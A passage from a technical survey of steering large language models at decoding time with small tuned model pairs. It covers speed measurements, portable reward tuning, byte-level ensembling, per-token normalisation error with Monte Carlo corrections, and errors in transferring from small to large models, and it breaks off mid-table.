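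Most of the slowdown comes from running the models in turn. None of the three depends on another's output until the end of a step, so they can run at the same time on separate GPUs and then exchange logits. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this exchange is about 64 kB per model at each step, which is easy within one machine. A pilot version by Liu and colleagues took about as long as a directly tuned model, but used three GPUs instead of one.

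### Drafting with the small aligned model

Speculative decoding also saves time by having a small model draft several tokens and a large one check them together. Checking a block takes little longer than generating one token because the GPU has to read all the large model's weights from memory once in either case, and for a single user this reading takes most of the time.

Emulated fine-tuning already has a suitable drafter in the small aligned model. The version that Mitchell and colleagues built works as follows.

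1. The small aligned model writes a block of, say, eight tokens on its own, one at a time. The program keeps the logits from each step.
2. The large base model and the small base model each process the whole block in a single pass. This gives their logits at all eight positions.
3. The program combines the three sets of logits at each position and samples a token from the result, using the same random seed that the drafter used there.
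4. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement. There it takes the combined model's token, discards the rest of the draft and starts a new block.

The slower procedure would have produced the same text, because the combined model would have chosen every token that remains.

Mitchell and colleagues measured the speed with a 7B pair and Llama 2 70B as the target. For prompts, they used the everyday chatbot requests and ELI5 questions from their main experiments.

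| Block size | Chatbot requests (tokens per second) | ELI5 (tokens per second) | Tokens gained per block (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 | – |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 8.5 |

Blocks of eight were fastest, at 2.3 to 2.5 times the original speed. The last column is calculated from the speeds on chatbot requests, using the small chat model's own speed of 28 tokens per second and assuming that checking a block takes as long as checking one token. The estimates are consistent with the combined model accepting each drafted token about 90% of the time. At that rate, it nearly always accepts a whole block of two but discards almost half of a block of 16.

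The 70B chat model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second on ELI5, so the steered model without drafting was about 1.5 times slower, consistent with the timings of Liu and colleagues. For the chatbot requests, at least one copy of the table lists the 70B model's speed as 0.2 tokens per second. This must be an error, because the steered model contains a 70B model and generated 6.0 tokens per second. A value of about 9.2 would fit the other results.

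With blocks of eight, the steered model was faster than the ordinary 70B chat model. The comparison favors steering, though, because the chat model could also run faster with the same small drafter. Drafting also helps less on a busy server, which already uses each read of the weights for many conversations and has less spare capacity for tokens it may discard.

Liu and colleagues suggest another way to save time, which is to run the small pair only at positions where its correction matters. The correction changes the top token at no more than a quarter of positions, but a program would have to predict those positions without running the pair.

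### Replacing the pair with one model

The decoder uses only the difference between the two small models' outputs, so a single network could learn to produce that difference directly. Chijiwa and colleagues call this portable reward tuning. Their reward network is a copy of the small base model whose outputs serve as rewards, one for each token in the vocabulary.

During training, the program adds the reward network's outputs to the log-probabilities of the small base model and applies the softmax. It then adjusts the reward network to make the correct next token more probable, while keeping the base model fixed. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, and it raises the reward of the correct token relative to the tokens that the base model would have produced anyway. At decoding time, the program adds rewards from the same network to the log-probabilities of a larger or newer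 target model with the same vocabulary.

Chijiwa and colleagues trained reward networks on a large set of instructions and tested them on arithmetic word problems and on following precise instructions. Accuracy was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning. They also timed both methods in milliseconds per token.

| | Llama 2 13B with 7B models | Llama 3 8B with 1B models |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 26.0 | 17.1 |
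| Emulated fine-tuning | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Portable reward tuning | 27.8 | 22.7 |

Removing one of the two equal models cut the extra time by 87% in the first case and 23% in the second, though it should have cut it by half. The 7B model added only 1.8 milliseconds to the 13B one, which is hardly possible if they ran in turn, so some of the work probably overlapped. In the second case, the gap between the two methods is about as large as the variation between measurements. The memory saving is more predictable, since the program holds one small model and one small cache instead of two of each.

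Training takes slightly more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because the fixed base model also has to run. In tests on image classifiers, each training step took 21% to 30% longer and used about 2% more memory. Having to train the reward network is a greater drawback. With proxy-tuning, a developer can instead download a small chat model and its base version and start at once, even if the chat model's training data are private.

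The reward network can also transfer poorly to larger models. On a programming test, a reward network trained with a 1B Falcon 3 model lowered the scores of the 7B and 10B target models. Chijiwa and colleagues explain that the 1B model had barely improved at code during training, so the rewards acted as noise.

*PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) shrinks the added component much further. At each step, its calibration module reads the target model's internal state just before the model computes its logits. The module compresses this state to a short list of numbers, expands the list to one correction for each token, and adds the corrections to the logits. As in proxy-tuning, an operator can adjust the strength of the corrections without retraining.

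Papernotes' *PALC*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives figures for a 7B model. The state has 4,096 numbers, the short list has 256, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the module has about 9.2 million parameters, or 0.13% as many as the model. The module increased the time to generate 128 tokens by 8%, from 1.79 to 1.93 seconds. Guiding the same model with a separate 7B reward model took 3.17 times as long as running it unguided.

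The module's effect was also smaller. With ties counted as half a win and GPT-5 as the judge, its responses won 58% of comparisons with the original model, 41% with a model trained directly by DPO, and 44% with the model guided by the 7B reward model. These results come from one 7B model and one preference dataset.

Developers also can't train a PALC module on a small model and attach it to a large one, because the module learns from the internal states of one particular model. PALC suits someone who has the target model's weights and wants an adjustable correction that adds almost no computation during decoding.

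### When is fine-tuning cheaper?

Fine-tuning requires a lot of computation upfront, while steering adds a little to every token, so the better choice depends on how much the model will be used. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, or about 420 billion operations per token for a 70B model. Steering with a pair of 7B models adds 28 billion operations to each token of later use, including prompt tokens. If the pair already exists, steering uses as much computation as fine-tuning once users have put 15 times as many tokens through the model as the training run would have.

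For example, a training run on 100 million tokens would save as much compute as it used after 1.5 billion tokens of use, or 1.5 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A popular service could reach this total quickly, but a research group might never reach it. For a 13B target and the same pair, the break-even ratio of usage tokens to training tokens is below three, so steering makes sense only for brief use.

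The true break-even point for supervised fine-tuning probably comes earlier, because generation uses a GPU's capacity less efficiently than training does and the measured slowdown at 70B was 1.5 rather than 1.2. Reinforcement learning moves the break-even point later, because the large model also has to generate many responses during training.

Hardware may matter more than the total number of operations. Full fine-tuning usually stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A 70B model needs over 1,100 GB for this, compared with 168 GB to run it with a pair of 7B models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B and 13B models on four A100 GPUs, but used 256 of Google's TPU chips for the 70B model. A group that can run a large model may therefore be unable to fine-tune it in full.

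Low-rank adapters weaken this argument because they train only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory. Developers can also merge the result into the weights, so it adds no computation at decoding time. With open weights, the economic case for steering is therefore strongest when the need is short-lived, such as trying out several strengths, auditing a model before release, or reusing one small pair on a series of new targets.

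### What must the owner of a closed model disclose?

Adapters require the target's weights, so steering should be most useful when the weights are private. In Liu and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment, however, the interface listed only five log-probabilities. It also couldn't continue a partial reply, which ruled out any task that needed more than one steered token.

This is why the experiment used a multiple-choice quiz, in which the whole answer is a single letter. Five log-probabilities were nearly always enough, since they included at least one of the four answer letters for 98.2% of questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers among some 3,500 questions. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the task avoids the main difficulties of steering a closed model.

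To steer a whole response, a decoder would need scores for many more tokens. If the interface lists 20, the decoder can reorder them but can't promote one that is missing. A correction sometimes has to promote a token to which the target model assigns very low probability. The decoder would also have to call the interface again after every token, because the next scores depend on the token just chosen.

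Interfaces in 2026 provide no more access than this, and some now provide less. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, describes an option to return the log-probabilities of each output token and up to 20 of the most probable alternatives. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one but gave a server error when asked for two or more. They reported that GPT-5.4 later returned 20, but its smaller version still failed.

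Reasoning creates another obstacle. OpenAI supports log-probabilities on GPT-5.4 only with reasoning switched off, and the original GPT-5 models reject requests for them with an error message that reasoning models don't support them. Even if the interface returned them for the final answer, the small pair couldn't be run on the full text that the target was continuing, because OpenAI supplies the reasoning only in encrypted form.

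Google also appears to have restricted access to log-probabilities in its newer models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained in 2025 how to retrieve them, and documentation from LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step. But a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working and now returned an error that the model doesn't support the feature. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does. These are individual users' reports, and Google can change its interface at any time.

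Owners of closed models have a commercial reason to be cautious about sharing detailed scores, which make it easier to train a copy of a model. Liu and colleagues urge companies to share output probabilities so that customers can adapt models whose weights stay private. A company could also run the decoder itself and let customers upload a pair of small models, which would keep the target model's scores private. For now, proxy-tuning whole responses is practical mainly for users of open-weight models and owners of closed ones.

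### Models with different vocabularies

Full logits are not enough if the small models and the target divide text into different tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so a Llama 2 pair can't directly steer a Llama 3 target. ALIGNBEAM handles mismatched vocabularies by translating the guide's most likely tokens and dropping those without a match. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids dropping any by combining the models at the byte level, which they all share.

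Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If every model can give a probability for each possible value of the next byte, the arithmetic works as before, with the 256 values in place of the vocabulary.

To find these probabilities, the program considers every way the model's tokens could cover the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end. In an invented example, the text ends in "hypot" and only three tokens fit. The model gives "hypothesis" a probability of 0.03, and "hypothetical" and "hypotenuse" 0.01 each. The first two continue with "h" and the third with "e", so the next byte is "h" with probability 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, and "e" with probability 0.2.

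Splitting the unfinished text into tokens and predicting the next one would give the wrong answer. OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but it gives the single token for "world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". In the training data, "world" is nearly always one token, so a separate "wor" leads the model to predict some other word.

The number of possible coverings could grow exponentially with the length of the text, but most of them use token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce. After Hayase and colleagues remove these, the remaining coverings differ only near the end of the text. In their test on English passages, the method needed, on average, less than one extra token of computation per passage. It predicted text almost as well as the original model, at 0.87 bits per character compared with 0.85.

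The method was used to steer the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of models from another developer, OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The figures are percentages.

| | AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 55.3 | 27.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct | 33.5 | 51.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 33.5 | 76.6 | 59.5 |

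The most impressive result is on arithmetic, where steering raised the score by 21 points, to well above that of either model alone. The prompts included worked examples, so the base model already had the answer format. The MMLU gain is larger but harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, perhaps because it had trouble answering in the required form without examples. On AlpacaEval 2, the steered model only matched the 1B expert, so the larger target model brought no measurable gain. Hayase and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

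Generating bytes is slower than generating tokens. An OLMo 2 token covers about 4.5 characters of English on average, so each of the three models needs over four times as many steps for the same text. The method also works only with tokenisers based on byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging common pairs of bytes. Most current open-weight models use such tokenisers.

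## Does token-by-token sampling match the intended distribution?

The theory behind emulated fine-tuning defines a distribution over whole responses, called the sequence-level target, but the decoder renormalises probabilities at every token. Sampling this way usually gives a different distribution from the target, even when every model is optimal for its reward. The gap has a simple formula, and its size depends on how much the models' predictions differ, how strongly the decoder applies that difference, and how long the response is.

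### One normaliser or many

At each step, the decoder divides the tokens' weights, which are the target model's probabilities times the expert-to-anti-expert ratios raised to the power λ, by their sum. Call this sum the normaliser, Z₁ at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Each normaliser depends on the text so far. For a whole response *y*, this gives

decoder(*y*) = product of the token weights / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

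The sequence-level target has the same numerator, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. But it divides by a single number Z, which is a sum over all possible responses. It follows that

sequence-level target(*y*) = decoder(*y*) × (Z₁ × Z₂ × …) / Z

The two distributions agree when the product of the normalisers is the same for every response to the prompt. This happens when an aligned model is contrasted with its own reference at λ = 1, because the reference model cancels. The weights are then the aligned model's probabilities, so every normaliser is 1.

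At other strengths, the normaliser is 1 only where the aligned and reference models agree. Where they disagree, it is above 1 when λ is greater than 1, and below 1 when λ is between 0 and 1. In proxy-tuning, the larger target model can move the normaliser above or below 1, even at λ = 1.

### A two-step example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The reference model picks A or B and then x or y, each with probability 0.5. The aligned model differs only after A, where it gives x a probability of 0.9 and y 0.1. At λ = 2, a token's weight is its aligned probability squared, divided by its reference probability. After A, the weights are 0.81/0.5 = 1.62 for x and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for y, so the normaliser is 1.64. At the first token and after B, both weights are 0.5, so the normaliser is 1.

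| Response | Reference | Aligned | Decoder at λ = 2 | Product of normalisers | Sequence-level target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 1.64 | 0.614 |
| A y | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 1.64 | 0.008 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.189 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.189 |

The sequence-level target starts with A 62% of the time, but the decoder does so only 50% of the time. After A, the odds of x versus y are the same under both. The error is entirely in the first token, where the aligned and reference models assign the same probabilities, so the decoder makes no correction.

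The gap is smaller when λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the normaliser after A is 0.89, and the sequence-level target starts with A 47% of the time. But the effect compounds over longer responses. If ten choices like the one between x and y followed A at λ = 2, the product of the normalisers would be 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. The sequence-level target would then start with A more than 99% of the time, while the decoder would still start with A 50% of the time.

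The same thing happens with real text. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two predictions to find people who are both. They scored 200 completions, normalising either at every token or once over complete strings. Normalising at every token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A word such as "a" is likely to follow either prompt, even though few of the phrases it begins are likely as complete answers to both.

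As a check, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the string-level scores and 0.090 with the token-level ones. The test used only one pair of prompts on an old model, and multiplying two full predictions is more drastic than adding a small difference.

### The value of an unfinished response

The decoder makes its first choice without using the value of each unfinished response. At strength λ, this value depends on the average of exp(λ × implicit reward) over the reference model's continuations. That average is 1.64 after A and 1 after B. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decoder can sample from the sequence-level target one token at a time if it has the exact average for every possible next token.

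An optimal aligned model's log-ratios already reflect this kind of value, but only for the strength at which the model was trained. At λ = 1, the average after A is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, the same as after B, so the aligned model's log-ratio is zero for both. Doubling the strength squares both terms, and the average after A becomes (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. The decoder instead doubles A's log-ratio, which leaves it at zero.

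One remedy is to train a separate network to estimate values. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call this network a prefix scorer. It predicts the average reward a response would earn if the base model wrote the rest. In the simplest training method, the base model writes many responses, a reward function scores each one, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every partial response. Another method trains each prediction to match the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, so the scorer can learn from responses that the base model didn't write. During decoding, the program multiplies the predicted values by a strength setting and adds the results to the base model's logits.

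Controlled decoding is optimal for an objective that weighs expected reward against KL divergence separately at each token, which Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge is more restrictive than the usual objective for whole responses. The two objectives can give very different results because exponentiating the average reward is not the same as averaging the exponentiated reward. In the two-step example, the average implicit reward is −0.51 after A and 0 after B. Controlled decoding at λ = 2 would therefore start with A only 26% of the time, further from the correct 62% than the plain decoder's 50%. At low strengths, the two kinds of value are nearly equal.

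### How errors grow with length

Errors in the estimated values build up over a response. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure how far each estimate is from the average of the estimates one token later. If the two always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, then after *t* tokens the decoder's distribution is within 2*t*ε of the intended one in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

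The result applies directly to logit arithmetic, where the decoder in effect estimates the value as the pair's ratio for the text so far, raised to the power λ. The average of this estimate one token later is the current estimate times the normaliser, so the error ε is how far the normalisers are from 1. For a response of 500 tokens, the bound is informative only if every normaliser is within about 0.1% of 1.

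The bound is pessimistic because normalisers far from 1 cause no error if their product is the same for every response. In the two-step example, ε is 0.64 and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, but the actual distance is 0.12.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which small errors add up. A base model writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The correct decoder writes *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*. The decoder then writes *a* 52.4% of the time. In 100 tokens this adds about two extra *a*'s, which is well within ordinary variation. In 10,000 tokens it adds about 240, nearly five standard deviations, and the two distributions barely overlap. The distance between the distributions grows with the square root of the length until they separate.

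Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't compound in this way if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. An aligned model's log-ratio to its own reference meets this condition at λ = 1, where every normaliser is 1. They suggest that this explains why implicit values seem to guide decoding better than separately trained ones. But the condition generally fails when the log-ratio is scaled or applied to a larger base model.

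A high strength also magnifies errors within a single step. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if each estimated value is off by at most η, the next-token distribution moves by at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation. If the value is the probability that a response will be safe, and each estimate is off by at most 0.05, this bound is 2.5% at λ = 1 and 24% at λ = 10.

### Correcting the samples

Importance weighting corrects the decoder without estimating any values. The program generates several complete responses, weights each by the product of its normalisers, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the two-step example, half the responses start with A and have a weight of 1.64, while the others have a weight of 1. The chance of picking one that starts with A is therefore 1.64/2.64, or 62%, which is the intended probability.

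The correction can be large. In a small example from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), a decoder that enforces a rule one token at a time produces a certain string 90% of the time, even though that string's weight is only 0.01.

The decoder already computes the normalisers, so the weights require almost no extra computation. However, the program must calculate them from log-probabilities, because the additive constants in raw logits would change the product of the normalisers.

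Generating enough responses takes a lot of compute. A common measure is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten responses with equal weights count as ten, but if one weight is far larger than the others, they count as about one. Chan and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the intended distribution from the decoder's. A divergence of 3 nats requires about 20 samples, and 10 nats about 22,000. As *Power-SMC* (2026) points out, weighting long sequences all at once makes the weights extremely uneven.

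Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation instead of at the end:

1. The program keeps several unfinished responses, called particles, and extends each by one token using the decoder.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by its latest normaliser.
3. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. This tends to duplicate heavy particles and drop light ones. All the weights are then made equal.

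According to *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), resampling to focus computation on the more promising particles often improves results greatly. However, it reduces variety, since many particles may descend from the same opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a remedy that follows resampling with random changes that preserve the intended distribution.

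Chan and colleagues combined pairs of models or prompts using ten particles and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they multiplied the models' probabilities, closer approximations to the string-level distribution were mostly associated with higher accuracy. Proxy-tuning with ten particles would require running all three models on ten responses and storing ten caches for each model.

Guarantees require far more particles. Zhu and Lu prove that over 60 million are always enough to come within a distance of 0.1 of the intended distribution for 500 tokens, an ε of 0.002, and values that change by at most a factor of two per token. This bound is a worst case and applies to particles extended by the base model alone. They also show that, for the hardest problems, the running time of any sampler must grow at least in proportion to (1 + ε) raised to two thirds of the length. Over 500 tokens,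 this factor is about 2 for an ε of 0.002, but 11 million for an ε of 0.05.

Another correction, Metropolis–Hastings, keeps only one current response. In each round, the decoder writes a new response. If the new response has a higher weight, it always replaces the current one. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to its weight divided by the current response's weight. In the two-step example, a new response that starts with A always replaces a current one that starts with B, while a new response that starts with B replaces a current one that starts with A 61% of the time. In the long run, 62% of the responses start with A. Under Zhu and Lu's assumptions, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but the process can still get stuck on one response when responses are long and their weights are very uneven.

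Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, builds a response by randomly adding a token or deleting the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. They tested it on a small model that completes sequences of brackets, using an opening unlike most of its training data. The model alone closed the brackets correctly 2.8% of the time. Guiding it token by token with a learned value function raised this to 58%, and VGB raised it to 93%. VGB took 393 steps on average, compared with 17 for token-by-token guidance.

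In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". With only a ban on tokens containing that letter, it wrote about a character who wants to buy "two hamburgars", because the ban took effect only after the decoder had started a word that needs an "e". VGB can go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini judged its stories more coherent than those produced by the ban alone.

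### Does the exact target match trained models better?

These corrections are worthwhile only if the sequence-level target is closer to what training would produce. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this for PoEM, which mixes the logits of several experts to predict a model trained on a new reward. They chose three weighted sums of text rewards, with two, four and eight experts, and decoded each at λ = 1 and at the strength that restores the correction's typical size. For each of 16 prompts, they sampled 64 responses of 96 tokens from the decoder and used importance weights to estimate the results for the exact product.

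| Experts | λ | KL between decoder and product (nats) | Effective sample size | Change in reward after reweighting | Relative KL, decoder | Relative KL, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 53% | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 48% | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 20% | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 21% | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
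| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 11% | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The decoder's distribution clearly differs from the exact product, and the gap widens with more experts and higher strengths. Yet reweighting changed the reward by at most 0.03 on a standardised scale. The decoder was also closer to the trained model than the exact product was in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at each token isn't what limits PoEM's predictions for these experts.

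This result fits poorly with the theory, because its guarantee about how close a mixture comes to the ideal optimum covers only the exact product. One possible explanation is that the trained models are not ideal optima. Their reinforcement learning ran for only 28 steps, which may have been too few for the models to adjust early tokens to rewards that depend on much later ones. The exact product could also magnify errors in the experts' log-ratios by carrying them back to earlier choices. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

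The result covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters, responses of 96 tokens, and experts trained briefly from the same reference model on properties such as readability. Experts this similar keep the normalisers fairly close to 1, unlike on the two GPT-2 prompts, where the choice of normalisation mattered a great deal. Proxy-tuning with a chat model makes larger changes and adds a target model of a different size, but neither experiment measured the gap for that setup.

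The divergence could also be larger for longer responses. If it grew in proportion to length, it would be between 6 and 28 nats at 1,000 tokens, depending on the setting. Importance weighting would then need between several hundred and more than a trillion samples, so even measuring the gap this way may be impractical for long chains of reasoning.

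## What fails to transfer from a small model to a large one?

Logit arithmetic would reproduce direct fine-tuning exactly if fine-tuning changed a large model's logits by the same amounts as a small model's. Hayase and colleagues describe proxy-tuning as an approximation that uses the difference between the small models' tuned and base logits in place of the same difference for the large model. The approximation is worst where fine-tuning would bring out an ability that only the large model has. It is also unreliable for tokens to which the small models assign very low probability.

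### The transfer error

For each token, the transfer error is

(small aligned − small base) − (large aligned − large base)

in logits, where the large aligned model is the one that the same training would have produced from the large base model. Adding the small pair's difference to the large base model's logits therefore gives the large aligned model's logits plus the error. In probabilities,

steered(token) = large aligned(token) × exp(error) / S

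where S makes the probabilities sum to 1. It equals the average of exp(error) over tokens drawn from the large aligned model.

If we know how large the errors can be, we can limit the KL divergence between the two models.

1. The logarithm of large aligned(token) / steered(token) is ln S − error. Its average over the large aligned model's tokens is the KL divergence, which is therefore the logarithm of the average of exp(error − average error).
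2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, says that this logarithm is at most (*b* − *a*)²/8 for any quantity that always lies between *a* and *b*.
3. If every error is between −δ and δ, then *b* − *a* is 2δ and the divergence is at most δ²/2.

An error that is the same for every token cancels in the softmax, so δ only has to cover how much the error varies between tokens. The same limit holds if the two models are swapped.

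Divergences add up over a response, so the limit for *n* tokens is *n*δ²/2. If δ = 0.2, the odds between any two tokens are wrong by a factor of at most 1.5, and the limit is 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens. At 20 nats, a typical response from the fine-tuned model is about 490 million times less probable under the steered model. The steered model's responses are not necessarily worse, since the two models could differ mostly in their choice of synonyms.

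The divergence comes close to the limit only if the fine-tuned model often splits its probability evenly between tokens with opposite errors. Where it gives 99% to one token, errors of up to 0.2 add at most 0.0009 nats. The divergence also depends on the type of training. *RAST* found that, at every model size it tested, the base model's top choice matched over 95% of the tokens in solutions the model wrote after reinforcement learning. If the errors were confined to the other 5%, the limit for 1,000 tokens would fall from 20 nats to 1. But errors at those 50 tokens could be much larger, and with δ = 1 the limit would be 25 nats.

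The bound compares two models that both generate one token at a time, so it doesn't need an extra term for the normalisation error of the sequence-level target. Its weakness is that δ is usually unknown, because measuring it requires the tuned large model that the method is meant to replace.

### Skills that only the large model has

Suppose a step in a solution has one correct next token, and fine-tuning helps the large model find it much more than it helps the small model. These probabilities are invented.

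| | Before tuning | After tuning or steering | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Large model, tuned directly | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Large model, steered | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.6 |

The small pair can transfer only what training changed in the small model. This one token adds 0.57 nats of divergence, as much as 28 tokens at the 0.02-nat limit. Over five such steps in a row, the directly tuned model would get every step right 33% of the time, and the steered model 0.2% of the time.

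Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of this kind, produced by a prompt instead of training. They prompted two base models from Google's Gemma 2 family to solve arithmetic word problems, either by answering directly or by reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the 2B model's accuracy from 5.8% to 13.3% and the 9B model's from 3.0% to 66.6%.

Steering doesn't always lose a skill like this. A small model can learn to start with a worked solution, and once the text has begun that way, the large base model's own logits favour sensible steps. The loss occurs at tokens that can't be chosen well without the skill itself.

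Liu and colleagues suggest that their results on code were weak because extra general pretraining adds little to a specialised model. But in their own comparison, the 70B code model beat the 7B one by 20 percentage points on one test and 14 on the other, so scale does help when the large model is itself trained on code. The difference between two general base models doesn't help, probably because it contains little of what the larger one would have gained from training on code. We can't tell from the scores whether that training would have drawn out an existing ability or taught the larger model more, but a 7B pair transfers neither.

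The case for a dormant ability is stronger on arithmetic. The steered 70B model scored 14 points lower than a 70B model fine-tuned on the same 7,500 problems. That is too few problems to teach a model of that size much mathematics, so the fine-tuning more likely made better use of what the model could already do.

Some failures occur even when the small model has the necessary skills. On the classification tasks where steering made Qwen3 14B slightly worse, the small model did very well after fine-tuning, and the problem lay in combining it with the other two models.

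### Rare tokens

If the small aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the small base model gives it 0.00001, steering multiplies the token's weight by 100. But the true probability could be 0.0001 in both cases. Each model would then be wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, and the whole correction would be an error.

Training does little to prevent such mistakes. If a token should have a probability of 0.0001 and a model gives it 0.00001, the average training loss rises by only 0.00014 nats. Giving 0.05 to a token that should have 0.5 is also a tenfold error, but it adds 0.83 nats, about 6,000 times as much. Estimates for rare tokens are therefore rough, and the ratio of two such estimates is even less reliable.

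But some very large ratios are correct, such as those that made the steered models put four hash marks before their final answers to arithmetic problems. The small expert gave that token a probability close to 1, whereas a spurious ratio usually involves a token that both small models give a low probability.

Mitchell and colleagues tested a filter that uses this distinction. It corrects only the tokens that are most probable under the small aligned model and leaves the others with the weight that model gave them. GPT-4 rated the responses for helpfulness and counted their factual errors.

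| Share of probability corrected | All | 95% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors per response | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.348 |
| Helpfulness (out of 100) | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.0 |

Helpfulness hardly changed. If the test used 256 prompts, as the main experiments did, the four error rates correspond to about 77, 74, 90 and 89 errors. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

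A strict filter may also do harm by blocking the large model's knowledge. In the second Yo-Yo Ma example, the small aligned model gave "Shanghai" 0.81, "1955" 0.10 and "Paris" 0.09, and the large base model's preference for "Paris", the correct answer, raised it to 0.79. With a 95% filter, all three tokens are corrected and the result stays the same. With a 90% filter, "Shanghai" and "1955" make up 0.91 between them, so "Paris" loses its correction and falls to 0.30, while "Shanghai" becomes the most likely answer at 0.37. The small model can assign a low probability to a correct answer as well as to nonsense.

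### How well do implicit rewards generalise?

Even common tokens can have unreliable ratios if the text differs from the small model's training examples. The small pair's log-ratio is an implicit reward, and two studies have tested how well such rewards rank unfamiliar responses compared with explicit reward models, which use an extra layer to output a score.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same preference data, starting from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each reward model learned from one of three datasets and was tested on held-out examples from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out examples, the two kinds were nearly even, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets,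 the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, usually by a small margin. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

In one of their tests, they kept the familiar prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Llama 3 8B, and used a reward model based on Gemma 2B to rank them. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one. This test is especially relevant to steering because a small pair faces a similar task when it scores text shaped by a larger model.

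Razin and colleagues investigated the cause, starting with an artificial example. They trained models to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward score the wrong paraphrases higher.

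They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
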